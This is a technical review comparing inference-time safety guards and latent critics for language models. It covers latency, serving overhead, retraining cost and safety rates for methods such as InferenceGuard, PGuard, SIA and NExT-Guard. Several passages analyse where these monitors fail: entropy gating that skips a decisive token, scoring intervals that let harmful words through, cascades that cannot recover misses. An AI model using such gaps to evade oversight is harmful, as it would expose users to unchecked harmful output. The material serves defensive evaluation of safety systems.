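Most of the delay arises because the base model generates 16,384 tokens for a full-length answer, 128 times as many as the user receives, even before any retries. Measured times were 33 times as long as the base model's on Beaver-7B and 65 times as long on Alpaca-7B. Many answers probably ended before 128 tokens, since a 7-billion-parameter model on one V100 could generate at most about 70 tokens in 1.1 seconds.

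The Best-of-N results confirm that the number of candidates determines the time taken. On Alpaca-7B, 100 candidates took 29 seconds, 200 took 58 and 500 took 145, which is always 0.29 seconds per candidate. At that rate, 128 candidates would take 37 seconds, close to the 39 seconds for beam search on both models and for InferenceGuard on Beaver-7B.

InferenceGuard needed a further 26 seconds on Alpaca-7B even without the critic. Retries are the likely reason, because Alpaca-7B had no safety training and more of its blocks fail, but they may not explain the whole increase. Beam search ended in an unsafe answer for 41 per cent of Alpaca-7B's prompts. If InferenceGuard had retried all four blocks for each of those prompts, the average would have risen by 0.41 × 39 = 16 seconds. Longer answers could account for some of the other 10 seconds.

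The critic itself should take very little time. It runs 384 times per answer, and even if the software ran it on one candidate at a time, reading its weights would take 384 × 1.6 milliseconds, or 0.6 seconds. The 6 seconds it added on Alpaca-7B more likely came from extra retries, since the critic can reject a block before the budget runs out. The timings also vary for reasons unrelated to the critic. Beam search with a fixed penalty for harm instead of a budget took 32 seconds on Alpaca-7B and 64 on Beaver-7B, with 128 candidates both times.

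These figures do not show that a latent critic saves time. The version of InferenceGuard without a critic scores unfinished blocks with the reward model and the cost model, which read text. If those models caused much of the delay, replacing them with a critic should have made the system faster, but the version with the critic was no faster on Beaver-7B and slower on Alpaca-7B. That version may still have called both models at every block, because one of the paper's scoring rules combines them with the critic. If it did, the comparison does not measure the effect of replacing them.

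A text scorer can add a long delay when it scores every candidate token, as in ARGS. ARGS writes only one answer, but its reward model has 7 billion parameters. At 16 milliseconds each, the 2,560 calls for a 128-token answer would take 41 seconds without batching. Scoring at every token can therefore take as long as InferenceGuard's whole search.

InferenceGuard is not suitable for real-time use as Ji and colleagues tested it, although its critic probably is. A person reading 250 tokens a minute would finish a 128-token answer in 31 seconds, before InferenceGuard had finished writing it. The reader could not start early, because the search keeps 32 different partial answers until the last round and the opening is not settled until then. The MLPerf interactive limits would allow 3.9 seconds for an answer of this length. MLPerf tests much newer hardware, but a faster GPU would speed up both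 InferenceGuard and the base model, so the ratio of their times would stay about the same.

Better batching could shorten the wait considerably. With all 128 candidates in one batch, the GPU would read the base model's weights once per token position, along with about 4.3 GB of the candidates' caches on average. At peak speed, 128 positions would take about 2.6 seconds, plus the time for scoring. Real software never reaches peak speed, but 2.6 seconds is far below 39. The batch would still fill a GPU that could otherwise write answers for 128 other users, so the search would reduce a provider's capacity even if each user hardly noticed the delay.

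### The price of editing hidden states

Methods that edit hidden states generate only one answer, and they are much faster. Karnik and Bansal timed three of them on 100 randomly chosen prompts. One of them, SAP, describes safe hidden states as a region with flat sides and moves unsafe states into it. The table shows seconds per answer. Its last column gives the number of gradient steps per token that Karnik and Bansal chose for RE-Control after trying several settings.

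| Base model | RL-BRT-Align | SAP | RE-Control | RE-Control's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.79 | 1.56 | 3.03 | 80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.91 | 1.75 | 5.76 | 200 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.16 | 1.94 | 4.09 | 100 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 3.30 | 80 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.40 | 2.67 | 11.73 | 200 |

Karnik and Bansal say BRT-Align is two to four times faster on average than SAP and RE-Control. They attribute this to sampling possible edits, whereas the other two methods use gradients. On gpt-oss-20b, BRT-Align was only about 10 per cent faster than SAP. They did not time the base models without steering, so the overhead of BRT-Align is unknown. By the earlier estimate, running its value function at every token should add around 1 per cent for Llama-2-7B, and the search for an edit adds more at the tokens that need one.

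RE-Control's delay depends almost entirely on how many steps it takes. If we take BRT-Align's time as the base model's, RE-Control added 24 to 29 milliseconds per step over a whole answer on the first four models and 47 on gpt-oss-20b. Ji and colleagues ran RE-Control with 30 steps and found that it added 0.6 seconds on Alpaca-7B and 0.8 on Beaver-7B, or 20 and 27 milliseconds per step. These figures are close to those for the first four models, even though the two groups used different models, prompts and settings. The number of steps also explains why RE-Control looks fast in one paper and slow in the other. Taking fewer steps makes it faster, but the edits may then be too weak to change the text.

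### Fitting a critic into serving software

Providers run language models in serving engines such as SGLang and vLLM, which batch tokens from many requests and change the batch as answers start and finish. A latent critic in such an engine must read the hidden states while they are still in GPU memory and track which request each state belongs to, without delaying the base model.

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard from Alibaba that does this in SGLang. PGuard takes hidden states from three layers of the base model, combines them with weights that vary from token to token, and outputs a risk score for each of 29 kinds of harm. It doesn't change how the model generates tokens, and the application decides what to do with a high score. PGuard has three versions. The stateless version judges each token's hidden states alone. The second keeps several moving averages of past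 states, some covering recent tokens and some reaching further back. The third uses a GRU, a gated memory similar to Kelp's.

A moving average $m$ changes with each new hidden state $h$ by

$$m_t = \alpha h_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1}$$

The direct way to process a prompt of 8,192 tokens would be to apply this update 8,192 times in a row, which wastes the GPU's ability to do many calculations at once. But the update is linear, so the software can expand it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example,

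$$m_3 = 0.5\,h_3 + 0.25\,h_2 + 0.125\,h_1 + 0.125\,m_0$$

Every average is a weighted sum of hidden states that the base model has already computed, so PGuard can compute all the averages for a section of the prompt with one matrix multiplication. The GRU version can't do this because its update is not linear. Instead, it summarises the whole prompt in a single attention step and starts updating its memory token by token when the answer begins.

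Lin and colleagues measured the overhead by alternating between running the base model with and without PGuard, over four rounds. They used three prompt lengths from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, answers of 512 tokens and eight requests at a time. The table shows percentage increases for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion for each token. Each range covers all three prompt lengths.

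| Version of PGuard | Time to first token | Time per output token | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 0.07–0.29 | 0.99–1.30 | 0.82–1.18 |
| Moving averages | 0.51–1.53 | 2.31–2.40 | 2.11–2.26 |
| GRU | 0.61–0.73 | 1.32–1.79 | 1.41–1.65 |

For a service that takes 15 milliseconds per token, a 2.4 per cent increase adds 0.36 milliseconds per token, or less than 0.2 seconds over a 512-token answer. On two smaller models, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, the largest increases were 3.56 per cent in time to first token and 3.07 per cent in time per output token. In some measurements, the 35-billion-parameter model was up to 0.93 per cent faster with the guard. A guard cannot speed up the model it reads, so differences of about one percentage point may be noise.

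These figures depend on careful engineering. Before optimisation, the GRU version reduced the large model's throughput by 3.48 per cent in one test. Several changes to the calculations lowered the loss only to 3.21 per cent. Lin and colleagues then let the GPU send out risk scores while it continued other work, instead of stopping for each transfer, and the loss fell to 1.29 per cent. Most of the delay they removed had come from waiting, so an estimate of delay based only on a critic's weights can be far too low.

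Computing scores only at intervals further reduced the loss in the same test, to 0.92 per cent. The memory still updates at every token. But with a score every ten tokens, the interval Lin and colleagues used in their accuracy tests, a warning can arrive up to nine tokens late. At 15 milliseconds per token, that is a delay of 135 milliseconds, during which a user may see several harmful words unless the software holds them back.

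On the 9-billion-parameter model, the weights of PGuard's GRU version take up about 0.03 GB and those of its moving-average version 0.44 GB, or around 16 million and 220 million weights at two bytes each. The smaller guard had the higher average F1 on finished answers, 86.0 against 83.3. A well-designed guard evidently doesn't need hundreds of millions of weights to detect harm, though forecasting harm may take more. The result doesn't show that smaller guards are better, because the two designs also differ in other ways. Ji and colleagues report results for only one size of critic, so it's unclear whether one a tenth as large would have done as well.

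A critic that reads the whole key-value cache is harder to serve. An engine could easily copy an 8 KB hidden state elsewhere, but the caches for InferenceGuard's 128 candidates take up 67 MB each, or 8.6 GB in total. In practice, the critic would have to run on the same GPU as the base model and read the cache in place, in whatever layout the engine uses.

### Text guards that run alongside

A text guard needs no access to the engine, so it can run on its own GPU and check each sentence while the base model writes the next, as SentGuard does. If a sentence has 20 tokens and the base model takes 15 milliseconds per token, the guard has 300 milliseconds for each check. A 7-billion-parameter guard can process all 20 tokens in one pass, which by the earlier estimates would take less than 20 milliseconds on a V100. If it checked every token separately, it would have to read its weights 20 times,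 which would take more than 300 milliseconds, so it would fall behind.

Checking once per sentence adds almost nothing to the time per token. The software can either hold each sentence back until the guard approves it or show the words before they are checked. Holding back the first sentence delays the first visible word by about 0.3 seconds, which many users would accept.

For a provider with many users, the cost of running a second model is a stronger argument for latent critics than the delay to any one answer. When Lin and colleagues loaded a GPU to capacity, adding a large separate guard raised the cost of serving to as much as 2.7 times that of the base model alone. The GRU version of PGuard added 3.6 per cent, and earlier guards that read the base model's internal states added between 4 and 18 per cent. PGuard is Lin and colleagues' own system, but their results agree with the simple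 estimate that a guard as large as the base model roughly doubles the computation.

### Steering only at uncertain tokens

A system can also save computation by calling an expensive critic less often. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the rule that multiplies each token's probability by an exponential of its predicted value. The critic is a language model, usually the same size as the base model, that reads text and scores the ten most likely next tokens. Doing this at every token takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary generation.

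Their method, SIA, applies the rule only where the base model is unsure what to write next. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

$$E_t = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

The entropy $E_t$ is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. If $E_t$ exceeds a threshold, the critic scores the candidates; otherwise, the base model continues alone. Hu and colleagues also tried steering random tokens, steering only the start of the answer, and using the base model's attention patterns to choose which tokens to steer. Entropy gave the best results across models and tasks. For safety, steering the opening tokens worked nearly as well as using entropy when the system steered only a few tokens, but it fell behind as the number grew.

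By their account, steering about 20 per cent of tokens matched the best of eight complete answers at an overhead of roughly 2 instead of 8. Adding the base model's own work gives

$$1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3$$

passes per token, so the saving is nearer to a factor of 2.7 than the factor of four that they report. It is a large saving either way. The best results came from steering between 20 and 80 per cent of tokens, and harmful prompts needed more steering than ordinary ones because the base models were less certain how to answer them. A safety system should therefore expect to be towards the expensive end of the range.

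Hu and colleagues also measured actual running time on an H200, a recent NVIDIA GPU. They compared Best-of-N alone with Best-of-N plus SIA, giving each enough candidates to reach the same quality. Adding SIA cut sampling time from 58.5 to 10.7 seconds for Qwen3-1.7B, from 85.4 to 9.1 for Qwen3-4B and from 51.5 to 2.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. Memory use roughly doubled because the GPU had to hold the critic as well. Best-of-N is itself slow, so this comparison doesn't show how much time SIA adds to ordinary generation.

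Entropy is an unreliable sign of danger. In the earlier car example, the next token was "call" with probability 0.75 or "wedge" with probability 0.25. The entropy is

$$-0.75 \ln 0.75 - 0.25 \ln 0.25 = 0.56$$

The best threshold in the experiments was usually around 1.0, so SIA would not have called the critic, even though this word determines whether the answer helps a thief. A choice between two tokens can never reach a threshold of 1.0, because its entropy is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may have large effects later in the answer.

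Skipping calls to a small latent critic that only monitors the text would hardly be worth this risk. If the critic adds 1 per cent at every token, skipping 80 per cent of the calls saves 0.8 per cent. Skipping makes sense when each call takes a lot of computation, as when a latent critic has to score candidate tokens and the base model must process every candidate first. A system could also run the critic at every token and start scoring candidates only when the predicted risk rises. In the car example, the safety head's forecast would be a better trigger than the entropy, because it depends on what would follow each of the two words.

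### Sending doubtful cases to a larger classifier

A cascade uses a cheap guard on all traffic and an expensive one only on what the first guard flags. If the cheap guard adds a share $c_1$ to the cost of serving, the expensive guard adds $c_2$, and the first guard flags a fraction $f$ of answers, the average overhead is

$$c_1 + f c_2$$

Lin and colleagues tested this arrangement with PGuard as the first guard and YuFeng-XGuard, a separate model that can reason about a case before its verdict, as the second. On answers to harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset, PGuard flagged 0.215 per cent. Suppose that PGuard adds 1.3 per cent and that running the second guard on everything would add 170 per cent, in line with the highest cost they measured. The cascade would then add

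$$1.3\% + 0.00215 \times 170\% = 1.7\%$$

On WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, versions of PGuard for two smaller models flagged between 4.4 and 5.4 per cent of answers that counted as harmless. If $f$ were 5 per cent, the overhead would be 9.8 per cent, most of it from the second guard. The first guard's false-alarm rate therefore affects the total overhead more than its size does.

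The second guard also reduced false alarms, cutting the share of harmless Alpaca answers that the system blocked from 0.215 to 0.056 per cent. But a cascade cannot recover harm that the first guard misses, because the second guard reviews only the answers that the first one flags. In a test on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into a harmful answer, PGuard caught 86.36 per cent of harmful answers with or without the second guard. The second guard raised precision, the share of flagged answers that were harmful, from 95 to 100 per cent. These percentages would fit a test with only 22 harmful answers, in which PGuard caught 19 and the second guard removed a single false alarm, so the test is weak evidence of how much a cascade helps.

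Because the second guard can correct the first guard's false alarms but not its misses, the first guard should have a low threshold. A lower threshold sends more traffic to the second guard, so the developer has to decide how much overhead to accept. The Alpaca figures leave plenty of room to lower the threshold, since under the same assumptions, the overhead would still be 5 per cent if $f$ rose tenfold to 2.15 per cent.

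Large AI companies have adopted the same pattern. According to Lin and colleagues, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) uses probes on the model's internal states to flag exchanges for a larger classifier. Training averages the probes' scores over a sliding window of tokens, which reduces the influence of any one odd token. Google DeepMind's probes for its Gemini models similarly pass on less than 10 per cent of traffic. If the second classifier adds the assumed 170 per cent overhead, running it on 10 per cent of traffic would add 17 per cent overall, although a smaller classifier could add less.

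In a cascade, most users wait only for the fast first guard, while those whose answers it flags also wait for the second. If the second check takes one second and affects 0.215 per cent of answers, the average wait grows by about 2 milliseconds, and the 99th-percentile wait may not change. If it affected 5 per cent of answers, many services would exceed their limit on the 99th-percentile wait. The longer wait would often fall on people with legitimate questions about medicines, weapons or crime, because the first guard is more likely to flag these than other harmless questions.

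## How quickly can the critic be adapted to a new rule or a new model?

A developer can change some of a critic's settings immediately. Teaching it a new safety rule should take between two hours and half a day on one older GPU, if a model for scoring answers under that rule already exists. Adapting it to a new base model takes longer because the developer has to sample new answers. These are estimates based on the published training details. Ji and colleagues say they wanted the critic to be easy to train so that it could be adapted quickly, but in their preprint they don't report a training time or describe adapting a trained critic.

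### Penalties, thresholds and budgets

Because InferenceGuard's critic has separate heads for safety and task cost, a developer can change the penalty for unsafe answers or the safety threshold without retraining the critic. The safety budget is harder to change. The critic's training labels record whether each answer stayed within a budget of 10. If the developer lowers the budget to 5, some labels become wrong, but a short script can correct them using the recorded costs. The critic also takes the remaining balance as an input. In training, the balance was 5 only partway through an answer, after half the budget had been used, so the critic's predictions for the start of an answer would be unreliable.

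A developer who expected to change the budget could train the critic on each answer several times, with a different starting budget each time. Ignoring the discount, an answer with a total cost of 12 would count as unsafe with a budget of 5 or 10 and as safe with a budget of 15. The critic could then handle any budget in that range without retraining.

### A new safety rule

If a company decides that its assistant must stop recommending doses of medicine, the developer can reuse the old answers and their hidden states as training data, because the base model has not changed. The developer has to score the answers again under the new rule and retrain the safety head. The task head's targets stay the same, but if the two heads share layers, the developer must either freeze those layers or retrain both heads together.

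The table estimates the time for each step with InferenceGuard's 187,000 sampled answers of up to 128 tokens, or about 24 million tokens. Ji and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. Except for the sampling time, the figures assume a V100 GPU running at peak speed, so real times would be longer.

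| Step | Time on one V100 |
|---|---|
| Sample and score 187,000 new answers | 15 hours |
| Score the stored answers again with a 7-billion-parameter cost model | 45 minutes |
| Recompute the hidden states of the stored answers | 45 minutes |
| Train a critic with 0.7 billion weights for 50 epochs | 11 hours |
| Train a critic with 34 million weights for 50 epochs | 30 minutes |

The sampling time comes from Ji and colleagues' Best-of-N tests, which took 0.29 seconds per candidate. Kanai and colleagues' tests took a similar 0.24 seconds per answer on a newer GPU. By these figures, adapting to a new rule would take about 12 hours with a critic as large as InferenceGuard's and about 2 hours with one as small as RE-Control's. A smaller critic is therefore much quicker to adapt, even though the difference in running time hardly matters.

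Storage can be a bigger problem than computing time. At two bytes per number, the last hidden states for all the answers take up

$$187{,}000 \times 128 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 196 \text{ GB}$$

The full key-value caches are 64 times as large as the last hidden states, because each of the 32 layers has a key and a value for every token. They take up 12.5 TB, not counting the prompts. Kanai and colleagues say that RE-Control used 349,000 prompts, and they mention the storage and training it needs but don't measure either. With one 128-token answer per prompt, its last hidden states would take up 366 GB. The number of different prompts may be smaller, since *Pref-CTRL* reports that the same dataset has 349,000 training examples, each with a post and two comments.

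The developer can delete these hidden states between updates, because the text of all 187,000 answers is less than 0.2 GB and the base model can recompute the states from it in the 45 minutes shown in the table. This works less well for a critic that reads the whole cache. The developer would need either 12.5 TB of disk space during training or a total of 37 more hours of computing to rebuild the caches in each of the 50 epochs.

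The old answers may also contain too few violations of the new rule. If one in a thousand recommends a dose, the critic has only 187 unsafe examples to learn from, and the developer will need new answers to questions about medicines. The estimates leave out the work of building a cost model for the new rule. If people have to label thousands of answers first, that could take weeks, much longer than training the critic.

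### New kinds of prompt

A critic trained on everyday questions, for example, may misjudge answers about computer code because its training data contained few similar hidden states. The reliable solution is to collect prompts of the new kind, sample answers to them and add these to the training data.

*Pref-CTRL* tested what happens without this step, using safety prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. With a critic trained on SHP, the Reddit dataset, two judge models rated the steered answers above the reference answers 83 and 75 per cent of the time. With a critic trained on HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, the figures were 80 and 67 per cent. HH-RLHF seems much closer in subject to the test prompts, so similarity of subject did not predict which critic would do better here. SHP's training set was more than twice as large, which may explain the difference. The test had no results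 for the unsteered base model, so it doesn't show how much either critic helped.

Some changes to the generation settings also require new training answers. InferenceGuard's critic was trained on answers of at most 128 tokens, sampled from the base model at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. If a provider raises the limit to 512 tokens, an answer that adds a cost of 2 every 32 tokens could reach a total of 32, well over the budget of 10. The old critic would rate the opening of that answer safe because, at the same rate, even the longest answers in its training data reached only 8.

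### A new base model

A new base model may represent the same text with completely different numbers. The last hidden state $o$ affects the next token only through the logits $Wo$. If $Q$ is any rotation, a model with hidden state $Qo$ and final matrix $WQ^{-1}$ produces the same logits:

$$(WQ^{-1})(Qo) = Wo$$

Two models can write identical text even if the hidden states of one are a rotated version of the other's, but a critic trained on one could fail completely on the other. For example, suppose a critic outputs the first number of a two-number hidden state. If a quarter turn changes the state from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the critic's output falls from 1 to 0. There is no reason to expect separately trained models to share an orientation.

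Sometimes a critic built for an old model cannot take input from a new one. Llama-3.1-8B has the same hidden-state width as the older 7-billion-parameter models, 4,096, so a critic that reads only the last hidden state would at least accept the new model's states. But Llama-3.1-8B's cache has 65,536 numbers per token instead of 262,144, so a critic that reads the cache would need new input layers.

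Fine-tuning is less disruptive because it starts from the existing weights. If it moves a hidden state by a small amount $\delta$, the output of a linear critic with weights $w$ changes by only $w \cdot \delta$. The critic may therefore still recognise the text correctly. But its forecasts can be out of date, because safety training is meant to change how often an unfinished answer ends in harm, which is what the critic predicts.

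Ji and colleagues do not report testing a critic trained for Alpaca-7B on Beaver-7B. *Pref-CTRL* also used two base models, Vicuna-7B and Hermes-3-8B, but did not try either model's critic on the other. These papers therefore don't show whether a critic still works after its model is updated.

A developer can quickly check whether an old critic needs retraining for a new model. Sampling and scoring 400 answers from the new model would take about two minutes at 0.29 seconds each. If the critic predicts from the prompts that 90 per cent of the answers will stay within budget but only 80 per cent do, the gap is about five standard errors and the critic needs retraining. Matching averages would not be enough to show that the critic works on the new model, because it could still rank individual answers badly.

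If the critic needs retraining, the developer could run the old answers through the new model instead of sampling new ones. This would take 45 minutes rather than 15 hours. Li and colleagues' results with Kelp suggest that a detector can tolerate reused answers when the two models write similarly. Reusing answers is riskier for a forecasting critic, because they show how the old model tended to continue.

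### Reusing features instead of training a detector

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, describe a detector that may be easier to adapt. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is called a feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as violence. To find the useful ones, the method takes conversations with a single safe or unsafe label each and records the highest value of every feature in each conversation. It then scores feature $j$ by

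$$s_j = \frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_{\text{safe}}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of those highest values and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. A feature that averages 3 in unsafe conversations and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.25, scores 2. NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. During generation, it multiplies each feature's current value by its score, adds up the results and stops the answer if the total exceeds a threshold.

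For a new rule, the developer supplies newly labelled conversations and ranks the features again. With 10,000 examples, the ranking should take minutes, since it needs only one pass through the model and some averaging, but someone still has to label the examples first. Fang and colleagues claim "instantaneous adaptation" to new threats but do not time it.

The evidence that NExT-Guard transfers between models is also limited. Fang and colleagues call the method training-free because it can use a public autoencoder made for the base model from which a guard was fine-tuned, but their experimental setup describes training an autoencoder on the guard itself, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen. They also applied the method to the ordinary Qwen3-8B and report F1 scores between 80 and 85 on three datasets when they used middle or late layers. This suggests that the same procedure works on two related models from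 the Qwen family, but it does not establish that features chosen for one would work unchanged on the other.

On answers, NExT-Guard's average F1 was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best earlier streaming guard. Almost the whole lead comes from one test set, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the earlier guard 63.7. On BeaverTails it scored lower, 81.2 against 84.6, and on Aegis2.0 the two were almost level. NExT-Guard checks for harm in the text already written. In a test on 300 answers in which people had marked the first unsafe token, its alarms came close to that point, which is soon enough to stop an answer but too late to choose a safer opening.

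### Writing the rule in the prompt

Some text guards need no retraining for a new rule because the rule is part of their input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, that take a developer's written policy together with the text to check. They reason about whether the text breaks the policy before giving a verdict. To ban advice on doses, the developer adds a paragraph to the policy. The guard also needs no change for a new base model, because it doesn't use that model's hidden states.

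The developer still has to make the policy clear and test it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* lists policy writers among the intended users, for tasks such as testing where to draw a line and generating examples. A badly worded ban on doses might also block the instructions printed on a packet of painkillers. Finding and fixing that mistake could take an afternoon but needs no GPU training.

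The guard's main drawbacks are accuracy and speed. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that large classifiers trained on labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that computing demands and delay can limit constant use of the guard. If the guard writes 200 tokens of reasoning at 15 milliseconds each, one verdict takes 3 seconds. That may be acceptable for occasional checks, but a system that steers every block would need many verdicts for each answer.

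A guard like this could also supply the missing cost model for a latent critic. At 3 seconds per batch of 50 answers, it could label all 187,000 stored answers in about three hours. The critic would learn to forecast the guard's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. A single verdict on a finished answer gives no costs for individual tokens, so there would be nothing to subtract from InferenceGuard's running balance until the end of the answer.

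### Steering with a reward model alone

Kanai and colleagues' method, AISP, searches for a good answer to each prompt separately instead of training a critic. A reward model guides the search over several rounds, so the developer adapts AISP to a new rule by replacing the reward model.

This replacement involves more work than it seems to. Kanai and colleagues tuned three settings on ten prompts. For one of them, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.7 with one reward model and from 60 to 480 with another, because the two models score on different scales. Four values for each setting give 64 combinations. Each prompt needs 32 rounds of 32 answers, and a round took 7.75 seconds on an A100 GPU. If every trial ran in full, the tuning would take

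$$64 \times 10 \times 32 \times 7.75 \text{ s} \approx 44 \text{ hours}$$

on that GPU. This is longer than the estimate for sampling new answers and training InferenceGuard's critic from the beginning. A developer could reduce it by trying fewer combinations or by rescaling the new rewards to match the old ones.

AISP also repeats its search for every prompt, generating 1,024 answers each time. After 183 prompts, it has generated as many answers as InferenceGuard needed to train its critic. InferenceGuard also samples 128 candidates per prompt. If we include these, AISP overtakes it in total answers after about 209 prompts. Training a critic therefore soon saves time for any service with regular traffic, while AISP makes sense for a few important prompts.

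AISP earned higher rewards than RE-Control in Kanai and colleagues' tests, averaging −1.46 against −5.67 with Vicuna-7B on SHP. But *Pref-CTRL* reports −2.65 for RE-Control with the same model family, dataset and reward model, so much of the gap may come from differences in tuning and answer length. AISP also generated 1,024 attempts at each prompt, while RE-Control generated only one answer.

### When is retraining quicker?

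When a rule must take effect the same day, editing a guard's policy is almost always quicker than retraining a latent critic. Retraining can be quicker if the base model is unchanged, a classifier for the new rule already exists and the stored answers include enough violations. A small critic could then be ready in a few hours, possibly sooner than people could write and test a detailed policy. Retraining would also compare well with AISP on speed if AISP's new reward model needed full tuning.

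When the base model changes, a text guard can keep working while the developer samples answers and trains a new critic. By these estimates, the two steps take about 26 hours on one V100. Sampling takes 15 of those hours, but it is easy to divide among several GPUs, so ten of them would cut it to 1.5. A provider that tests a new model for several days before release could train the critic in that time, but further fine-tuning before release could make the critic's forecasts outdated again.

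## How much safer do the answers become, and when does the critic misjudge?

In the main test by Ji and colleagues, InferenceGuard raised the share of safe answers from 29 to 91 per cent for Alpaca-7B and from 76 to 100 per cent for Beaver-7B. Most of this gain came from searching through many candidates, and the critic added less than three percentage points. RL-BRT-Align, the more successful of BRT-Align's two versions, made between 54 and 85 per cent of previously offensive answers inoffensive. In both studies, the model that judged the final answers had also supplied the critic's training scores, so the real gains are probably smaller.

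### InferenceGuard against other methods

The test set from PKU-SafeRLHF has 3,400 prompts. The examples Ji and colleagues print include requests for help with a cyberattack on a bank and with selling counterfeit goods. An answer counted as safe if its accumulated cost stayed within the budget of 10. A separate reward model scored helpfulness.

The competing methods were designed to raise reward, so Ji and colleagues adapted them to take account of harm. One adaptation, known as a Lagrangian penalty, ranks candidates by

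$$c_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{safety}}$$

where $\lambda$ was usually 5. For Best-of-N and beam search, they also tried InferenceGuard's running budget. The table gives results from the 2025 preprint.

| Method | Alpaca-7B: safe (%) | Alpaca-7B: reward | Beaver-7B: safe (%) | Beaver-7B: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.47 | 6.15 | 75.89 | 5.83 |
| RE-Control, Lagrangian | 29.7 | 6.19 | 75.9 | 5.91 |
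| Best of 200, Lagrangian | 54.2 | 5.25 | 85.8 | 6.61 |
| Best of 200, budget | 60.07 | 7.51 | 97.76 | 9.01 |
| Beam search, Lagrangian | 50.19 | 6.58 | 87.35 | 8.63 |
| Beam search, budget | 58.89 | 8.29 | 97.36 | 10.31 |
| ARGS, Lagrangian | 75.8 | 3.21 | 81 | 2.26 |
| ARGS, cost model | 81.6 | 0.19 | 98.4 | 0.01 |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14 | 7.08 | 99.7 | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04 | 6.81 | 100 | 10.27 |

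The ARGS results show why a safety rate means little without a measure of helpfulness. Guided by the cost model, ARGS made 98.4 per cent of Beaver-7B's answers safe, but the average reward fell almost to zero. Ji and colleagues explain that most of its answers are very short, and several of the printed ones are barely grammatical. A meaningless answer still counts as safe because it contains nothing harmful. On Alpaca-7B, InferenceGuard was the only method that made more than 80 per cent of answers safe and still had a higher reward than the base model.

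The budget worked better than the Lagrangian penalty in every direct comparison. Suppose two answers are within budget, the first with a task cost of −9 and a safety cost of 1, the second with −5 and −1. Their Lagrangian scores are −4 and −10, and the software picks the lower score, so it rejects the first answer even though it is more helpful and safe enough. Ji and colleagues describe these methods as too safe on answers that are already safe. The penalty can also accept a harmful answer if it is helpful enough to outweigh the harm. When each version chose from 200 Alpaca-7B answers, the Lagrangian version found a safe one for 54 per cent of prompts and the budget version for 60 per cent.

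A lower average cost therefore doesn't guarantee more safe answers. When Best-of-N with the Lagrangian penalty had 500 candidates instead of 200, its average cost improved from −0.72 to −1.27 and its reward rose, but its safety rate fell by two points. (These averages can't be on the same scale as the budget. The base Alpaca-7B has an average cost of 1.33, yet 70 per cent of its answers exceed 10. If both figures measured the same total, the remaining answers would have to average below −19.)

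### How much of the gain came from the critic?

Beam search with a budget is InferenceGuard without retries or a critic, so the table allows a rough division of the gain:

| Step | Gain on Alpaca-7B | Gain on Beaver-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Block search with a budget | 29.4 points | 21.5 points |
| Retrying failed blocks | 29.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Adding the critic | 2.9 points | 0.3 points |

On Alpaca-7B, the critic accounts for about 5 per cent of the improvement. It was added last, when there was little room left to improve. It still cut the remaining unsafe answers by about a quarter, from about 403 to 305 if the test used all 3,400 prompts. A difference of that size is unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts. It might still depend on the particular critic, since Ji and colleagues report one result per setting and another training run could produce a better or worse critic.

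The critic's contribution also depends on which of InferenceGuard's scoring rules the test used. If the software also queried the cost model about unfinished blocks, the critic was an extra filter that added three points. If the software used the critic alone, the critic replaced all those queries and performed slightly better than they did, which would be much stronger evidence that it can predict harm.

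On Beaver-7B, the 0.3 points correspond to about ten answers. The perfect score means that none of the 3,400 trials produced an unsafe answer, but the true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 0.09 per cent, or about one in 1,100, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Alpaca-7B's answers became safer but earned less reward. Retries lowered the average reward from 8.29 to 7.08, and the critic lowered it further to 6.81, probably because Alpaca-7B almost never answers some of these prompts safely. Best-of-N with a budget should return a safe answer whenever it has sampled one, but with 500 candidates it returned one for only 66 per cent of prompts. For the other third, all 500 answers must have exceeded the budget. If even one in a hundred of the model's answers to a prompt were safe, all 500 samples would be unsafe less than 1 per cent of the time.

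Retries help on these prompts by forcing the model to write text it would otherwise hardly ever produce, so it isn't surprising that the answers become clumsier as they become safer. Beaver-7B already answered most prompts safely, and the search barely lowered its reward.

### BRT-Align as a monitor

Karnik and Bansal tested BRT-Align on five open models with three sets of prompts. BeaverTails covers 14 categories of harm, RealToxicity consists of sentence openings that may lead to toxic text, and UltraSafety contains 3,000 jailbreak prompts. They trained the critic only on BeaverTails, so the other two sets tested whether it could handle new prompts.

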